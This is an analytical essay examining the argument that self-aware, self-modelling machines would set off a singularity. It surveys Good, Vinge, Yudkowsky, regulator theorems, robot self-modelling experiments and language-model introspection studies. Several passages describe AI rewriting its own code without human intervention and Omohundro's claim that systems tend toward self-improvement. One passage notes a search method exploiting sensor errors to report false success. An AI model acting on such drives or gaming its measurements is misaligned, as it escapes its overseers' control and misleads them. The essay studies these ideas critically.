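# Self-awareness, repeated self-modelling and the argument that a self-aware machine would trigger a singularity

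## The argument from self-awareness to a singularity, step by step

A technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI), advances so fast that people can no longer foresee or control what follows. The most discussed route is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design still better ones, and capability rises very rapidly to far beyond the human level. The idea goes back to the 1950s, and its early form was about engineering skill. Another form starts from self-awareness. On this view, the ability to examine oneself sets off the rapid improvement, and humans, who also have this ability, have not improved this way only because they forget too much and think too slowly.

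Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A system that models itself adapts better than one that models only its environment.
2. Repeated passes of self-analysis, in which the system examines itself and then examines its own examining, yield further gains.
3. Limited memory and slow thought stop human beings after a few passes, and a machine lacks those limits.
4. Each improvement makes the next one easier or quicker.
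5. So development accelerates into a singularity.

The first four steps are premises and the fifth is the conclusion. Someone can accept that self-knowledge helps and still deny that it keeps helping, or that it speeds anything up.

### A chess program that examines itself

An adaptive system changes its behaviour in response to what happens so as to do better at some goal. One example is a chess program that plays against the clock and adjusts its play after each loss. To choose a move, the program represents the board and works out which positions could follow. This representation is its environment model, which it uses to predict what its surroundings will do.

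Now suppose the program reviews its last thousand games and finds that it blunders three times as often with less than a minute left. It stores this finding and from then on plays its openings faster to leave more time for later moves. It now has a self-model, which is an internal representation that a system uses to predict its own body, internal states or behaviour. Because the self-model guides its play, the program also has self-awareness in the sense the argument requires.

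A pass is one complete round in which a system examines itself and updates its self-model. On its next pass, the program checks how well it detects time trouble. It finds that its warnings come too late in complicated endgames, because it counts seconds and ignores how many plausible moves the position offers. A later pass might examine whether the games it used for that check were a fair sample.

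"Pass" is used here as an ordinary word and doesn't name an established theory, but related ideas exist. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), the statistician I. J. Good described "learning of type II", in which a system improves the procedure by which it improves its procedures, "and so on". The researcher Michael Timothy Bennett has a hierarchy of first-, second- and third-order selves. Unlike passes, which repeat one activity, his orders are different abilities (telling one's own interventions from mere observations, modelling a listener, binding one's future self), and he ties them to conscious experience.

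The value of repetition depends on how fast the gains shrink. Suppose the first pass wins the program ten extra games in a hundred, and every later pass adds half as many as the one before. A player who stops after three passes gains 17.5 games, while the total for one who never stops approaches 20. Freedom from human limits then adds at most 2.5 games, so the third premise matters only if later passes keep producing substantial gains.

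The program could learn about its blunders from its game records, which any spectator can study. It could also inspect its own search to see how often its preferred move was still changing when it had to move because time was short. A report based on that search would be introspection, which means a system reports its own internal states using access that an outside observer of its behaviour lacks.

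A program that finds a fault in itself must still fix it. If it rewrites the code that manages its time, that is self-modification, which covers any change a system makes to its own code, weights (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), memory or tools. Recursive self-improvement also requires that AI improves AI and that the improved AI carries out the next improvement. The time each round of this loop takes is the generation time. Our chess program never enters the loop. It may know its blunders perfectly and still be no better at writing chess programs, because playing chess and programming are different skills. The self-awareness argument depends on self-analysis making a system better at building better systems, which does not follow from the argument's first three premises.

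### Self-awareness without experience

Self-awareness here means having a working model of oneself that guides behaviour, so the program in the example need not feel anything. Whether such a system has experiences makes no difference to the argument. Engineers have long used functional definitions like this. *Report on DARPA Workshop on Self-Aware Computer Systems*, by Amir, Anderson and Chaudhri, covers a 2004 workshop held by DARPA, the US military's research agency. It reserves "explicit self-awareness" for a system whose self-model is in a form that its general reasoning can use and communicate. It classes insects, and operating systems that watch and correct their internal processes, as merely self-monitoring. One of the test problems it proposes is Kriegspiel, a chess variant in which players must reason about what they do and do not know.

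In the workshop report, Amir and colleagues also borrow an illustration from the AI pioneer John McCarthy. A fish cannot review its past swimming in order to swim better, take lessons from a more experienced fish, or contemplate the design of a fish better suited to certain waters. A self-aware swimming robot, they say, could do all three. A singularity would need the third ability, which requires considerable knowledge of hydrodynamics as well as self-knowledge. On the first premise, they write that adaptivity and robustness do not necessarily require explicit self-awareness, although many researchers expect that systems will need it to become more adaptive than those of 2004.

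### Two senses of "singularity"

In the strict sense, a singularity is growth that reaches infinity at a finite date in a model. Exponential growth never does this. A quantity that doubles every year is about a million times larger after twenty years, but it is still finite on every date. A quantity that grows as 1/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is the present time and *T* is a fixed future date, exceeds every bound as *t* approaches *T*. Its percentage growth rate, which is also 1/(*T* − *t*), keeps rising until then.

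Growth with a rising percentage rate is super-exponential, but it need not end in a singularity. A quantity that grows as *e* to the power *t*² has a growth rate of 2*t*, which rises without limit, yet the quantity is finite at every date. A quantity reaches infinity in finite time only if its doubling times shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, as in Ray Solomonoff's series, where each doubling takes half as long as the last.

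Most people who use the word "singularity" mean it in the loose sense of change too fast to foresee or control. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who did much to spread the term, calls the event "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control" in *Technological Singularity* (1993), although an exponential curve has no singularity in the strict sense. He also quotes Stanislaw Ulam's recollection of a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann had in mind normal technical progress, without superhuman intellect.

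The difference affects how strong the fourth premise must be. The loose conclusion may be true if improvements come quickly, even at a steady exponential rate, but the strict one requires particular conditions on how the gains feed back, which speed alone does not meet.

### From Good to Vinge to "seed AI"

Alan Turing had already said in 1951 that thinking machines would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012). Good added a mechanism in 1959. He said that once somebody had built a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, its owners could set it to designing a better one, and an "explosion" would then occur.

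The famous version came six years later in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and an intelligence explosion would follow. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits Good with the basic argument.

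Good's inference depends only on skill at designing machines. He never mentions self-awareness, and he discusses consciousness only in relation to the brain and the nature of meaning. A machine could satisfy his definition and design its successor without a model of itself, as an engineer designs a turbine. Good also doubted that the builders of the first such machine would need to understand intelligence. He thought it might be possible to copy the structure of the brain without understanding it, and to make up for a careless design with more components.

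His remarks on memory bear on the third premise. He estimated that a person can learn at most ten million statements in a lifetime. A computer of the 1960s could already store that many, and an ultraintelligent machine could also record all its experiences in detail and recall them perfectly. But he thought the "near magic" of human memory lay in finding the relevant item among millions, rather than in storage, and he expected that a machine would need millions of units working in parallel to compete. A self-examining machine would face the same difficulty, because a complete log of its past passes is useful only if it can find the relevant entry.

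Vinge added the language of waking to the argument. Two of his four routes to superhuman intelligence are computers that are "awake" and large networks that "wake up" together with their users. The other two are intimate links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He also wrote of "self-aware machines" and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

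He bases his case for a runaway on the speed of simulation. Animals, he argues, often adapt no faster than natural selection can work. Humans can run what-ifs in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines would run such simulations much faster still. These are simulations of the world, so the argument supports building better and faster environment models and does not depend on self-awareness.

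Vinge was also wary of relying on speed alone. He calls a human mind that merely runs faster "weakly superhuman", and asks whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. Acceleration that comes only from running the same kind of mind on faster hardware is called a speed explosion. The dog example is a problem for anyone who relies heavily on the third premise, since a mind that cannot understand its own workings may gain little from running a million times faster. Vinge also describes a future without a singularity, in which the fourth premise fails because nobody has automated the design work needed to keep improving hardware, so hardware stops improving.

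The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the term "seed AI", gave self-knowledge a proper place in the argument. LessWrong's *Seed AI* entry defines the term as a general AI that improves itself by recursively rewriting its own source code without human intervention. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) points out that people can think about their thoughts but not about their individual neurons. They cannot watch themselves form a memory or allocate attention, let alone adjust how they do it. A machine mind might have far better access to its own workings and be able to act on what it found. He lists this as one of ten possible advantages, alongside new hardware, faster sequential thought and direct sharing of skills between systems.

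Yudkowsky also distinguishes two kinds of feedback. Human culture is weakly self-improving, because knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge but the brains doing the learning stay much the same. A seed AI would be strongly self-improving, because its improvements would change the improver. Even so, he expects the human programmers to do nearly all the work at first. A primitive system would stop once its fixed set of routines had found every improvement they could, like an optimising compiler, which makes other programs run faster without changing their design. A somewhat better system would need exponentially more computing power for each equal step forward. Extra passes are nearly worthless at both stages, so the second premise fails there, even on the account of Yudkowsky, who believed the conclusion.

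Stephen Omohundro (2007) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced goal-seeking systems will have a motive to model their own operation and improve themselves, and will tend to do so unless their designers counteract the tendency. If he is right, such systems will try to improve themselves, but how much each attempt gains them and how soon the next can follow are separate questions.

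### What kind of evidence bears on each step

Experiments can test the premise that self-models help. The cleanest design takes two systems that differ only in whether they have a self-model, changes something, such as a robot's body or the rewards in a game, and compares how well they cope. Amir and colleagues cite a result of this sort. Standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and reward, tend to recover slowly when the rewards suddenly change. Adding even a minimal "meta-cognitive loop", which detects departures from what the system expected, assesses them and puts a remedy in place, significantly improved performance. This result supports the premise for one pass of self-modelling. To support it for repeated passes, an experiment has to count them and measure what each one adds. Theorems about how completely a system can represent or predict itself are also relevant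 to repeated passes.

Assessing the premise about human limits requires comparing measurements of human memory, and of how many levels of thought about thought people can manage, with what machines gain from more memory and computing time. Machines also have limits. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) analyses the limits that computation itself places on recursive self-improvement.

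Whether each improvement makes the next one easier is an empirical question about research and engineering. The evidence includes records of programs that rewrite themselves, figures on how much effort successive past advances required, and, since AI now helps to build AI, measurements from the laboratories where that is happening. Supporting the conclusion that a singularity would follow requires growth models that show which rates of feedback produce which curves, and data covering enough time to tell the curves apart. Over a few years, an exponential can look much the same as the early part of a curve that reaches infinity in finite time.

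## What a self-model adds to a model of the environment

Several theorems show that a competent system must in some sense model what it controls, but they do not show that it must also model itself. The case for the first premise therefore depends on arguments about when self-knowledge would be useful, and on experiments with robots, neural networks and animals.

### The good regulator theorem

In cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, a regulator is whatever keeps a system in a wanted condition, as a thermostat keeps a room warm. The field's most famous theorem comes from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* counts more than 1,700 citations of the paper. If the 1970 title were true as stated, any adaptive system would need a model of its environment,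 and a system that regulates its own body would seem to need a self-model too.

The theorem concerns three sets: *S*, the events that can occur in the system; *R*, the actions the regulator can take; and *Z*, the outcomes. A fixed table gives the outcome for each pair of event and action, and the probabilities of the events in *S* are also fixed. A regulator is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each event. Conant and Ashby measure its success by the entropy of the outcomes, *H*(*Z*) = Σ *p*(*z*) log 1/*p*(*z*), which is zero if the outcome is always the same and grows as probability spreads more evenly across outcomes. An optimal regulator minimizes this entropy. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in response to a given event, so its behaviour is a function *h* from *S* to *R*.

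To prove this by contradiction, suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same event by producing outcome *z*₁ and sometimes by producing *z*₂. Moving a little probability towards whichever outcome is already more common would make the distribution more uneven and lower its entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. Every action an optimal regulator uses for a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without raising the entropy.

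If cold and mild days are equally common, a thermostat that heats a house on every cold day and never on mild ones keeps it at 20°C, and the entropy of the temperature is zero. If the thermostat heats on only half the cold days, the house is at 20°C three quarters of the time and at 10°C the rest, and the entropy rises to 0.81 bits. The function *h* for the first thermostat is "cold, heat; mild, do nothing", and in the theorem its model is just this pair of rules.

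The good regulator theorem proves much less than its slogan suggests. Conant and Ashby point out that some optimal regulators are not models, though they call these unnecessarily complex. The theorem also leaves out regulators that do well without being optimal. Its criterion is how constant the outcome is, so a broken heater that holds a house at an uncomfortable 40°C in all weathers scores perfectly. Finally, the function *h* may be constant. If one action is best whatever the system does, a regulator that ignores the system and always takes that action counts as a model of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, make this last objection and conclude that a fixed rule of action is no meaningful evidence of a model. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that Conant and Ashby's title and summary may be the most misleading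 he had seen on a mathematical paper.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, offer a replacement that covers every good regulator, including one that regulates itself. They count some combinations of agent state and environment state as good. An agent is a good regulator if some of these good combinations form a group that the agent and environment never leave once they enter it. An observer can then attribute beliefs to the agent. For example, if a working heater is only ever on when the room is between 19°C and 22°C, the observer may say that the heater, when on, "believes" that the temperature is in that range. Virgo and colleagues prove that such beliefs always change as a reasoner's would, given the agent's actions and what its sensors detect.

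An animal that regulates its own body temperature falls under the theorem, but the model that the theorem attributes to it is still a model of its environment, so self-regulation does not by itself require a self-model. The model attributed to a regulator can also be trivial. A doorstop counts as a good regulator because it keeps a door open, yet it has only one state, and the belief attributed to it never changes. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. They conclude, against Conant and Ashby, that an engineer designing a regulator does not always need to build a model first.

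### What competence forces a system to represent

Richens and colleagues assume more than steady regulation and prove a stronger conclusion. Their agents must reach goals made up of several subgoals in order, in a world whose state they can fully observe. An agent's failure rate δ is the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best achievable chance, across all goals with up to *n* subgoals. The researchers prove that anyone who can query such an agent about its choices can recover the probabilities of each action's effects on the world.

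The method infers a probability from the agent's choice between two goals. Suppose a robot's push opens a certain door with probability *P*. The robot must push the door a hundred times, and it commits beforehand to opening it either at most *k* times or more than *k* times. A competent agent picks the likelier goal. As *k* rises, its choice flips at about 100*P*, so the flip point gives an estimate of *P*. For a goal with *n* subgoals and an agent with failure rate δ, the error in the estimate is at most √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))). For *P* = 0.5 and a failure rate of 10%, that is about 0.11 with 51 subgoals and 0.05 with 201. Richens and colleagues also tested the procedure on agents trained in a random world of 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered model was still accurate on average and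 improved with the length of the goals that the agents could handle.

The theorem does not apply to an agent that optimises only the immediate result of its next action. Richens and colleagues show that such an agent can be optimal even if its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. For agents with longer-term goals, the proof shows that their behaviour contains this information, but not whether they use it to plan.

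*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends this kind of result to agents that choose partly at random, see only part of the world and do well only on average. In general, a competent agent must represent the distinctions that its tasks test, but need not represent others. Nayebi does not discuss self-models, but the same reasoning applies to them. An agent must represent a fact about itself when its success depends on that fact and it cannot work the fact out from what it currently observes.

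One of Nayebi's theorems, about memory, quantifies the loss from leaving such a fact out. Suppose a robot's leg may have cracked in a fall an hour ago, and its camera view is the same either way. The robot has to bet on whether it will cross the room within a minute, and the chance is 90% with a sound leg and 10% with a cracked one. If its memory keeps no trace of the fall, it must bet the same way in both cases. Betting on success is right for the sound leg, but with a cracked leg that bet wins 10% of the time when the opposite bet would win 90%, so the robot loses 89% of the achievable success. The average loss over the two cases is 44%. Only a record of the robot's own condition can reduce this loss, since choosing between the bets at random leaves it unchanged.

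### When a model of oneself should pay

The cracked leg is an example of the most obvious condition, in which the body or the software changes while the world stays the same. If a walking robot's motor fails, its model of the environment remains correct because the floor hasn't changed, but its old gait stops working.

A self-model should also help where results depend on the system's own future choices and limits. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that can either repair a broken machine or go and find an engineer. The better course depends on how often the robot botches such repairs. Similarly, for the chess program that learned of its blunders under time pressure, the value of a complicated endgame depends on how well it will play with forty seconds left, which it could not work out from even perfect knowledge of chess positions.

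A self-model also helps an agent deal with other agents. Someone who plans a joint action has to know what the partners expect, and those expectations are partly about the planner. For example, two people carrying a sofa downstairs do better if each knows how the other will interpret a pause. In competition, the same knowledge helps an agent become harder to predict. A poker player who knows her own habits can break them before her opponents exploit them.

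Where none of these conditions holds, a self-model is a burden because it takes memory and computing time, and an inaccurate one leads to errors. A factory arm that repeats one movement behind a fence, with a technician on call, gains little from modelling its own joints.

### Is the self one more object in the world?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that a self-model introduces anything new. A robot's leg is a physical object, so a good environment model, which already covers tables, doors and the robot's shadow, can cover the leg too. On this view, "self-model" is a name for one part of the environment model, and the first premise claims only that a more complete model is better than a less complete one.

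The theorems partly support the sceptic. In the work of Richens and colleagues, the recovered probability that a push opens the door depends on both the arm and the hinges, and does not separate their effects. A system could hold thousands of such probabilities and predict well without containing an identifiable model of its arm.

If the arm weakens, every number that involves it becomes wrong, and a system that stores only the combined numbers has to relearn them one by one. A system that represents the arm's strength separately can change that one quantity and update all its predictions about doors, drawers and boxes together. This is the advantage of modelling the self separately from everything else. Doing the same for a favourite tool would help in the same way. The self is special only in degree, because the body takes part in everything the system does and errors about it therefore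 affect the most predictions.

Comparing systems with and without a self-model could show how much a self-model helps in practice, provided that both have the same number of adjustable parameters, the same training data and the same computing time. The system without a self-model would use the spare capacity for a larger general model. Otherwise, the system with a self-model might do better simply because it is bigger. The robot experiments only partly match this design.

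### A robot that works out its own shape

The best-known of them dates from 2006, when Josh Bongard and two colleagues at Cornell University built a four-legged robot that inferred its own body plan. It had eight motorised joints, sensors for the joint angles and two tilt sensors. It started with information about its parts, but not about how they were connected. In principle they could form a chain, a tree or the actual four-legged cross.

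The procedure runs in a cycle:

1. The robot makes an arbitrary movement and records how its body tilts.
2. A search program produces 15 candidate self-models, each a simulated body, that would explain the recorded tilts.
3. The program looks for the movement about which the 15 candidates disagree most.
4. The robot performs that movement and records the result, which counts against some candidates, and the program returns to step 2.

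After 16 movements, the robot uses the most accurate candidate as a simulator to test different gaits, then performs the best one. If later tilt readings differ from the self-model's predictions, the cycle starts again. When the researchers removed the lower part of one leg, the new search kept the existing body plan and varied only the limb sizes. A separate self-model allows this kind of efficient update. The robot discovered that the leg was shorter and developed a new gait.

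In step 3, the robot picks a movement that the candidate models predict differently, because a movement they all predict alike would not help it choose between them. To measure the value of this step, the researchers compared the full method with two others that used random movements. One made all 16 movements before fitting the models, and the other alternated random movements with fitting. The researchers ran each method 30 times on the intact robot and 30 times after the damage, with about the same number of simulations for each method.

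| | Random movements, models fitted at the end | Random movements, models refitted each time | Movements chosen for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean number of simulations before damage | 262,080 | 246,893 | 262,024 |
| Runs that found the correct body plan, of 30 | 7 (23%) | 8 (27%) | 13 (43%) |
| Mean error of the self-model before damage | 9.62 cm | 9.70 cm | 7.31 cm |
| Mean number of simulations after damage | 292,430 | 278,140 | 296,000 |
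| Mean error in the length of the damaged leg | 5.60 cm | 4.55 cm | 2.17 cm |

The chosen movements gave better self-models throughout. The evidence on the body plan is thin, since chance could produce a gap of 13 successes against 7 in 30 runs. The evidence is firmer after the damage, when the chosen movements more than halved the error in the robot's estimate of the broken leg's length, which was actually 9.7 cm.

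But all three methods in the table build self-models, so the experiment tests how a robot should learn about its body and provides little evidence about whether it should have a self-model at all. The only trials without one used 30 random movement patterns, which moved the robot in no particular direction, while the gaits planned on the self-model generally carried it forwards. Almost any sensible method would do better than random movement. The researchers' case against trial and error on the real machine rests on earlier work, in which robots without internal models needed hundreds or thousands of physical tests to learn to walk or to recover.

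Each turn of the cycle is one pass of self-analysis. The comparison reports accuracy only after the sixteenth pass, so it cannot show whether later passes improved accuracy less than early ones. The robot cannot measure the error of its models directly, but it can measure how far they disagree, which may help it judge its own self-knowledge. Across the 30 runs, error tended to be higher when disagreement was higher (a rank correlation of 0.43, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly).

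### Keeping a wrong self-model and learning where it fails

Seven years later, *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (Koos, Cully and Mouret, 2013) compared a method that uses a self-model with methods that have none. The robot had six legs, 18 motors and a depth camera to estimate how far it had walked. Even when a leg is missing, the robot keeps its engineers' simulation of the undamaged body as its self-model and learns which behaviours the simulation predicts poorly.

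The program holds a population of 100 candidate gaits and improves them in simulation over 1,000 rounds. Every 40 rounds it picks one gait at random and runs it on the real robot for three seconds, for a total of 25 real trials. After each trial it compares the distance walked with the distance predicted. A second program uses these comparisons to learn to estimate how far reality will differ from the simulation for any gait, based on the pattern in which the feet touch the ground. The search then favours gaits that are fast in simulation and that the simulation is likely to get right. If a leg has broken, gaits that rely on it don't match their predictions, so the search shifts towards gaits that hold it in the air or hardly use it, without the robot ever diagnosing the fault.

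Koos and colleagues compared this with three other methods. Local search makes a random change to the robot's current gait and keeps the change if the robot walks further. Policy gradient tries 15 small variations at a time and moves each setting in the direction that seems to help. Neither uses a self-model. The third was their own implementation of Bongard's method. All began from random gaits, and the researchers ran each method five times per condition. The table gives the distance covered in three seconds. The figures for the two learning methods are calculated from the differences between medians that Koos and colleagues report.

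| Condition | Original gait | T-Resilience, 25 trials | Local search, 25 trials | Local search, 50 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 78 cm | 76 cm | 17 cm | 31 cm |
| Left middle leg without power | 26 cm | 61 cm | 27 cm | 28 cm |
| Front right leg shortened | 25 cm | 45 cm | 16 cm | 27 cm |
| Right hind leg lost | 0 cm | 30 cm | 21 cm | 28 cm |
| Right middle leg lost | 15 cm | 65 cm | 19 cm | 23 cm |
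| Two legs lost | 10 cm | 45 cm | 27 cm | 35 cm |

Koos and colleagues tried policy gradient on the first four conditions, where it reached between 14 and 27 cm after about 30 trials. With equal numbers of trials, T-Resilience beat both methods in every condition, though its lead over local search for the lost hind leg could be due to chance. The column for 50 trials shows local search after 20 minutes, the same running time as T-Resilience. With equal running time, the lead was not statistically reliable for either the shortened leg or the lost hind leg. The lost hind leg was hard because about half of the real trials tipped the robot over, and the program learned nothing from those.

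This comparison is good evidence that a self-model reduces the number of physical trials needed, but weaker evidence for the value of self-modelling itself, because the two methods did not have equal resources. T-Resilience ran about 100,000 simulated walks on 16 processor cores, and its self-model contained everything its engineers knew about the robot's legs, weight and joints. Local search started with none of that. A fairer comparison would give the rival method the same knowledge and computing power in another form, such as a large library of gaits prepared in advance.

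More surprisingly, Bongard's method never found a working gait for the damaged robot. Its median results ranged from 19 cm forwards to 29 cm backwards, and a full run took about 250 minutes, compared with 19 for T-Resilience. Sometimes the method inferred the wrong body. At other times the self-model was adequate, but a gait that worked in simulation failed on the floor because no simulation captures every slip and scrape. Koos and colleagues tested their own version of a competitor's method, on a more complicated robot with a noisier sensor, so the failure does not invalidate the method's success in 2006. But it does suggest that more self-knowledge is not always better, since a robot with an outdated self-model and a good sense of that model's errors did better than one that tried to update its self-model.

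That sense of error is a small example of a later pass examining an earlier one. The robot has a model of its body and a second model of where the first one fails. The second model was clearly useful here, because it let the robot use a self-model that was wrong about a whole leg. But Koos and colleagues expect that after severe damage the robot would also need to update the underlying self-model, and they propose combining the two methods. Nobody in this line of work added a third layer to test whether it would help.

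The self-model also guarded against measurement errors, although its designers had not built it for that. The camera system sometimes overestimated how far the robot had walked, and in several runs local search, which simply pursues a high reading, found gaits that caused this error. T-Resilience avoided these gaits because it counted a reading far above the prediction as a mismatch. A system that can predict its own performance has some protection against false reports of success, including those it would otherwise learn to produce.

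In T-Resilience, engineers have to write the self-model. In 2025 Hod Lipson, a member of the 2006 team, and two colleagues had robots learn one from brief video of their own movements, with no prior description of their mechanics. The robots learned to predict their shape, how their joints move them and what their motor commands do, then used the self-model to plan motions, detect abnormalities and recover from damage. This removes much of the human labour from self-modelling, and with it one of the main objections to T-Resilience as a model for autonomous machines, but a control of equal capacity is still needed.

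### Networks that predict their own activity

A robot's self-model describes its body, but the argument about a singularity requires systems that also model their own thinking. A simple version of this exists for neural networks. In *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) trained networks to classify images or text while also predicting their own activations, the numbers their internal units produce while processing an input.

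Training a network means adjusting its weights to reduce a measure of error. Premakumar and colleagues used the sum *w*_c *L*_c + *w*_s *L*_s, where *L*_c is the classification error, *L*_s is the average squared difference between predicted and actual activations, and the coefficients *w*_c and *w*_s set how much each error counts. Because the activations depend on the weights, the network can reduce *L*_s either by getting better at predicting its activations or by making them easier to predict. Similarly, a person can forecast her day better by studying her habits or by adopting a routine.

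Networks that had learned to predict themselves were simpler than those that had not, whether they were trained on handwritten digits, small colour photographs or film reviews. In most cases, they became simpler still as self-prediction counted for more in training. The researchers used two measures of complexity, the spread of the weights in the final layer and an estimate of how many parameters the network effectively uses, and the results held for both. They removed the self-predicting outputs before measuring, so that the networks compared had identical structures, and trained every version ten times.

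Adding self-prediction left the networks' accuracy on digits and photographs the same or slightly lower, and raised it a little on film reviews. In the digit task, networks with only 64 or 128 hidden units stopped learning to classify when self-prediction had a weight of 20 or 50. A small network can meet such a heavily weighted objective by keeping its activations nearly constant, which makes them trivial to predict but useless for telling a 3 from an 8.

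This experiment is cleaner in one respect than those with robots, because the networks with and without self-prediction had the same structure. But the self-predictions played no part in the networks' decisions, so the networks had self-models without self-awareness in the functional sense. Neither the networks nor their tasks changed after training, so the experiment did not test the circumstances in which a self-model should be most useful. It also compared self-prediction only with having no extra task. A penalty on large weights, a standard technique for keeping networks simple, might have had the same effect. The evidence on what language models can report about their own workings is separate.

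### Modelling one's own attention

Attention here means selecting some of the available information for further processing. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano, a co-author of the study of self-predicting networks, holds that the brain keeps a simplified predictive model of its own attention, which he calls an attention schema. Several groups have built attention schemas into artificial agents. According to Premakumar and colleagues' summary of the results, the schema helps an agent control its attention, improves performance modestly when the agent works alone, and improves it greatly when several agents have to cooperate. They credit the cooperation result to Liu, Bolotta, Zhu and Bengio.

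If the pattern holds up, the largest benefit of self-modelling may be social. Premakumar and colleagues propose that learning to predict oneself makes one simpler and therefore easier for others to predict. They compare this to lions hunting in a group, where each animal has to anticipate the others. Their experiment showed that the networks became simpler, but did not test whether a second network could predict them more easily. Being easier to predict would also be a disadvantage for an agent with opponents.

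A social benefit only partly supports the argument about a singularity. It would help teams of AI agents that work together on research, but it gives no reason to expect that a single machine examining itself alone would gain an advantage.

### Monkeys that decline a test

Animal experiments are another way to test the value of knowing one's own mind. In 2001 the psychologist Robert Hampton showed rhesus monkeys a picture and then made them wait. On most trials, the monkey could then take or decline a memory test, in which it had to pick out the picture from several. On the rest, it had to take the test. The monkey received a favourite food for a correct answer, nothing for a wrong answer, and a guaranteed but less attractive food for declining.

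The monkeys scored higher on tests they had chosen than on tests they had to take. They declined the test more often when Hampton showed no picture at the start, which left them nothing to remember. The forced trials come close to removing only the self-model, since the monkey keeps its memory but can't use what it can tell about that memory to decide whether to take the test.

Researchers disagree about whether the monkeys were judging their own memories. The monkeys had to choose whether to take the test before its pictures appeared, so they could not have been reacting to the difficulty of the test itself. One interpretation is that a monkey checks whether it remembers and decides accordingly. A more sceptical one is that it has learned through reward to decline whenever a certain cue is present, such as having looked away from the screen or having only a faint trace of the picture, much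 as it might learn to press a button when a light dims. A faint memory would then affect the choice without the monkey representing it as a memory, or as its own.

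## What language models know about themselves

Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, raise the same doubt as Hampton's monkeys. They learn by predicting text and can answer questions about themselves, but a correct answer may rest on a cue that anyone could see. Comsa and Shanahan reported in 2025 that a model could write a sentence and then correctly identify its own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks each next word. But according to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a model that has just written a "crazy" sentence on request generally reports a high temperature, whatever the actual setting. It seems to judge by how wild the sentence looks, as any reader could. Song and colleagues later found that models predict their own temperature no better than they predict other models'. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a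 review of interpretability research, cites this result as evidence against introspection.

Introspection requires access to one's own workings from the inside, which researchers call "privileged access". The first premise of the singularity argument does not strictly need it, since the chess program benefited from records that any spectator could read. Privileged access matters more for Yudkowsky's claim that a machine might observe far more of its own workings than people can of theirs. Without it, a machine's self-examination would have no advantage over examination by an engineer or a rival system.

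### Facts from text and habits from training

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) point out in *Looking Inward* that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, can truthfully say that it is GPT-4o without introspection, because that fact is probably in its training data or instructions. The statement "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" may not be evidence of introspection either. If trainers repeatedly marked the model's answers as wrong, another model that saw the same feedback would reach the same conclusion about it.

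More surprisingly, a model can describe a habit that nobody has described to it. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) summarises an experiment in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a narrow set of examples. The resulting models could state the habit, as in "The code I write is insecure". They had drawn a general conclusion about themselves from particular cases, which is real self-knowledge and could be useful. But anyone who read the same examples could draw the same conclusion, so the result does not establish privileged access.

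*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) concludes that what models say about themselves may also be true of language models in general, and describes these statements as "generic" in its title. A model trained on a lot of text about language models can describe a typical one, and the description will often fit that model too.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

Binder and colleagues designed their main experiment to rule out this kind of general knowledge. They gave a model a prompt and asked about a property of the answer it would give. For example, a model that would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should say that the second character of its response would be "u". It had to answer without first writing the continuation or any reasoning. In other tasks, it had to predict whether its next number in a sequence would be even, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of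 two options.

The researchers fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, drawn from six datasets, and tested it on six others. Before this training, models did about as well as a rule that always guesses the most common answer. The training raised GPT-4o's average accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%.

The control was a second model that received the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. If the first model relied only on patterns in the examples to predict its own behaviour, the second should predict that behaviour equally well.

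| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

GPT-4o predicted Llama, an open model from Meta, less accurately than Llama predicted itself, even though GPT-4o was the more capable model. Llama also predicted GPT-4o less accurately than GPT-4o predicted itself, so a difference in general ability cannot explain the advantage of self-prediction. More data did not close the gap either. In a separate analysis, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2%.

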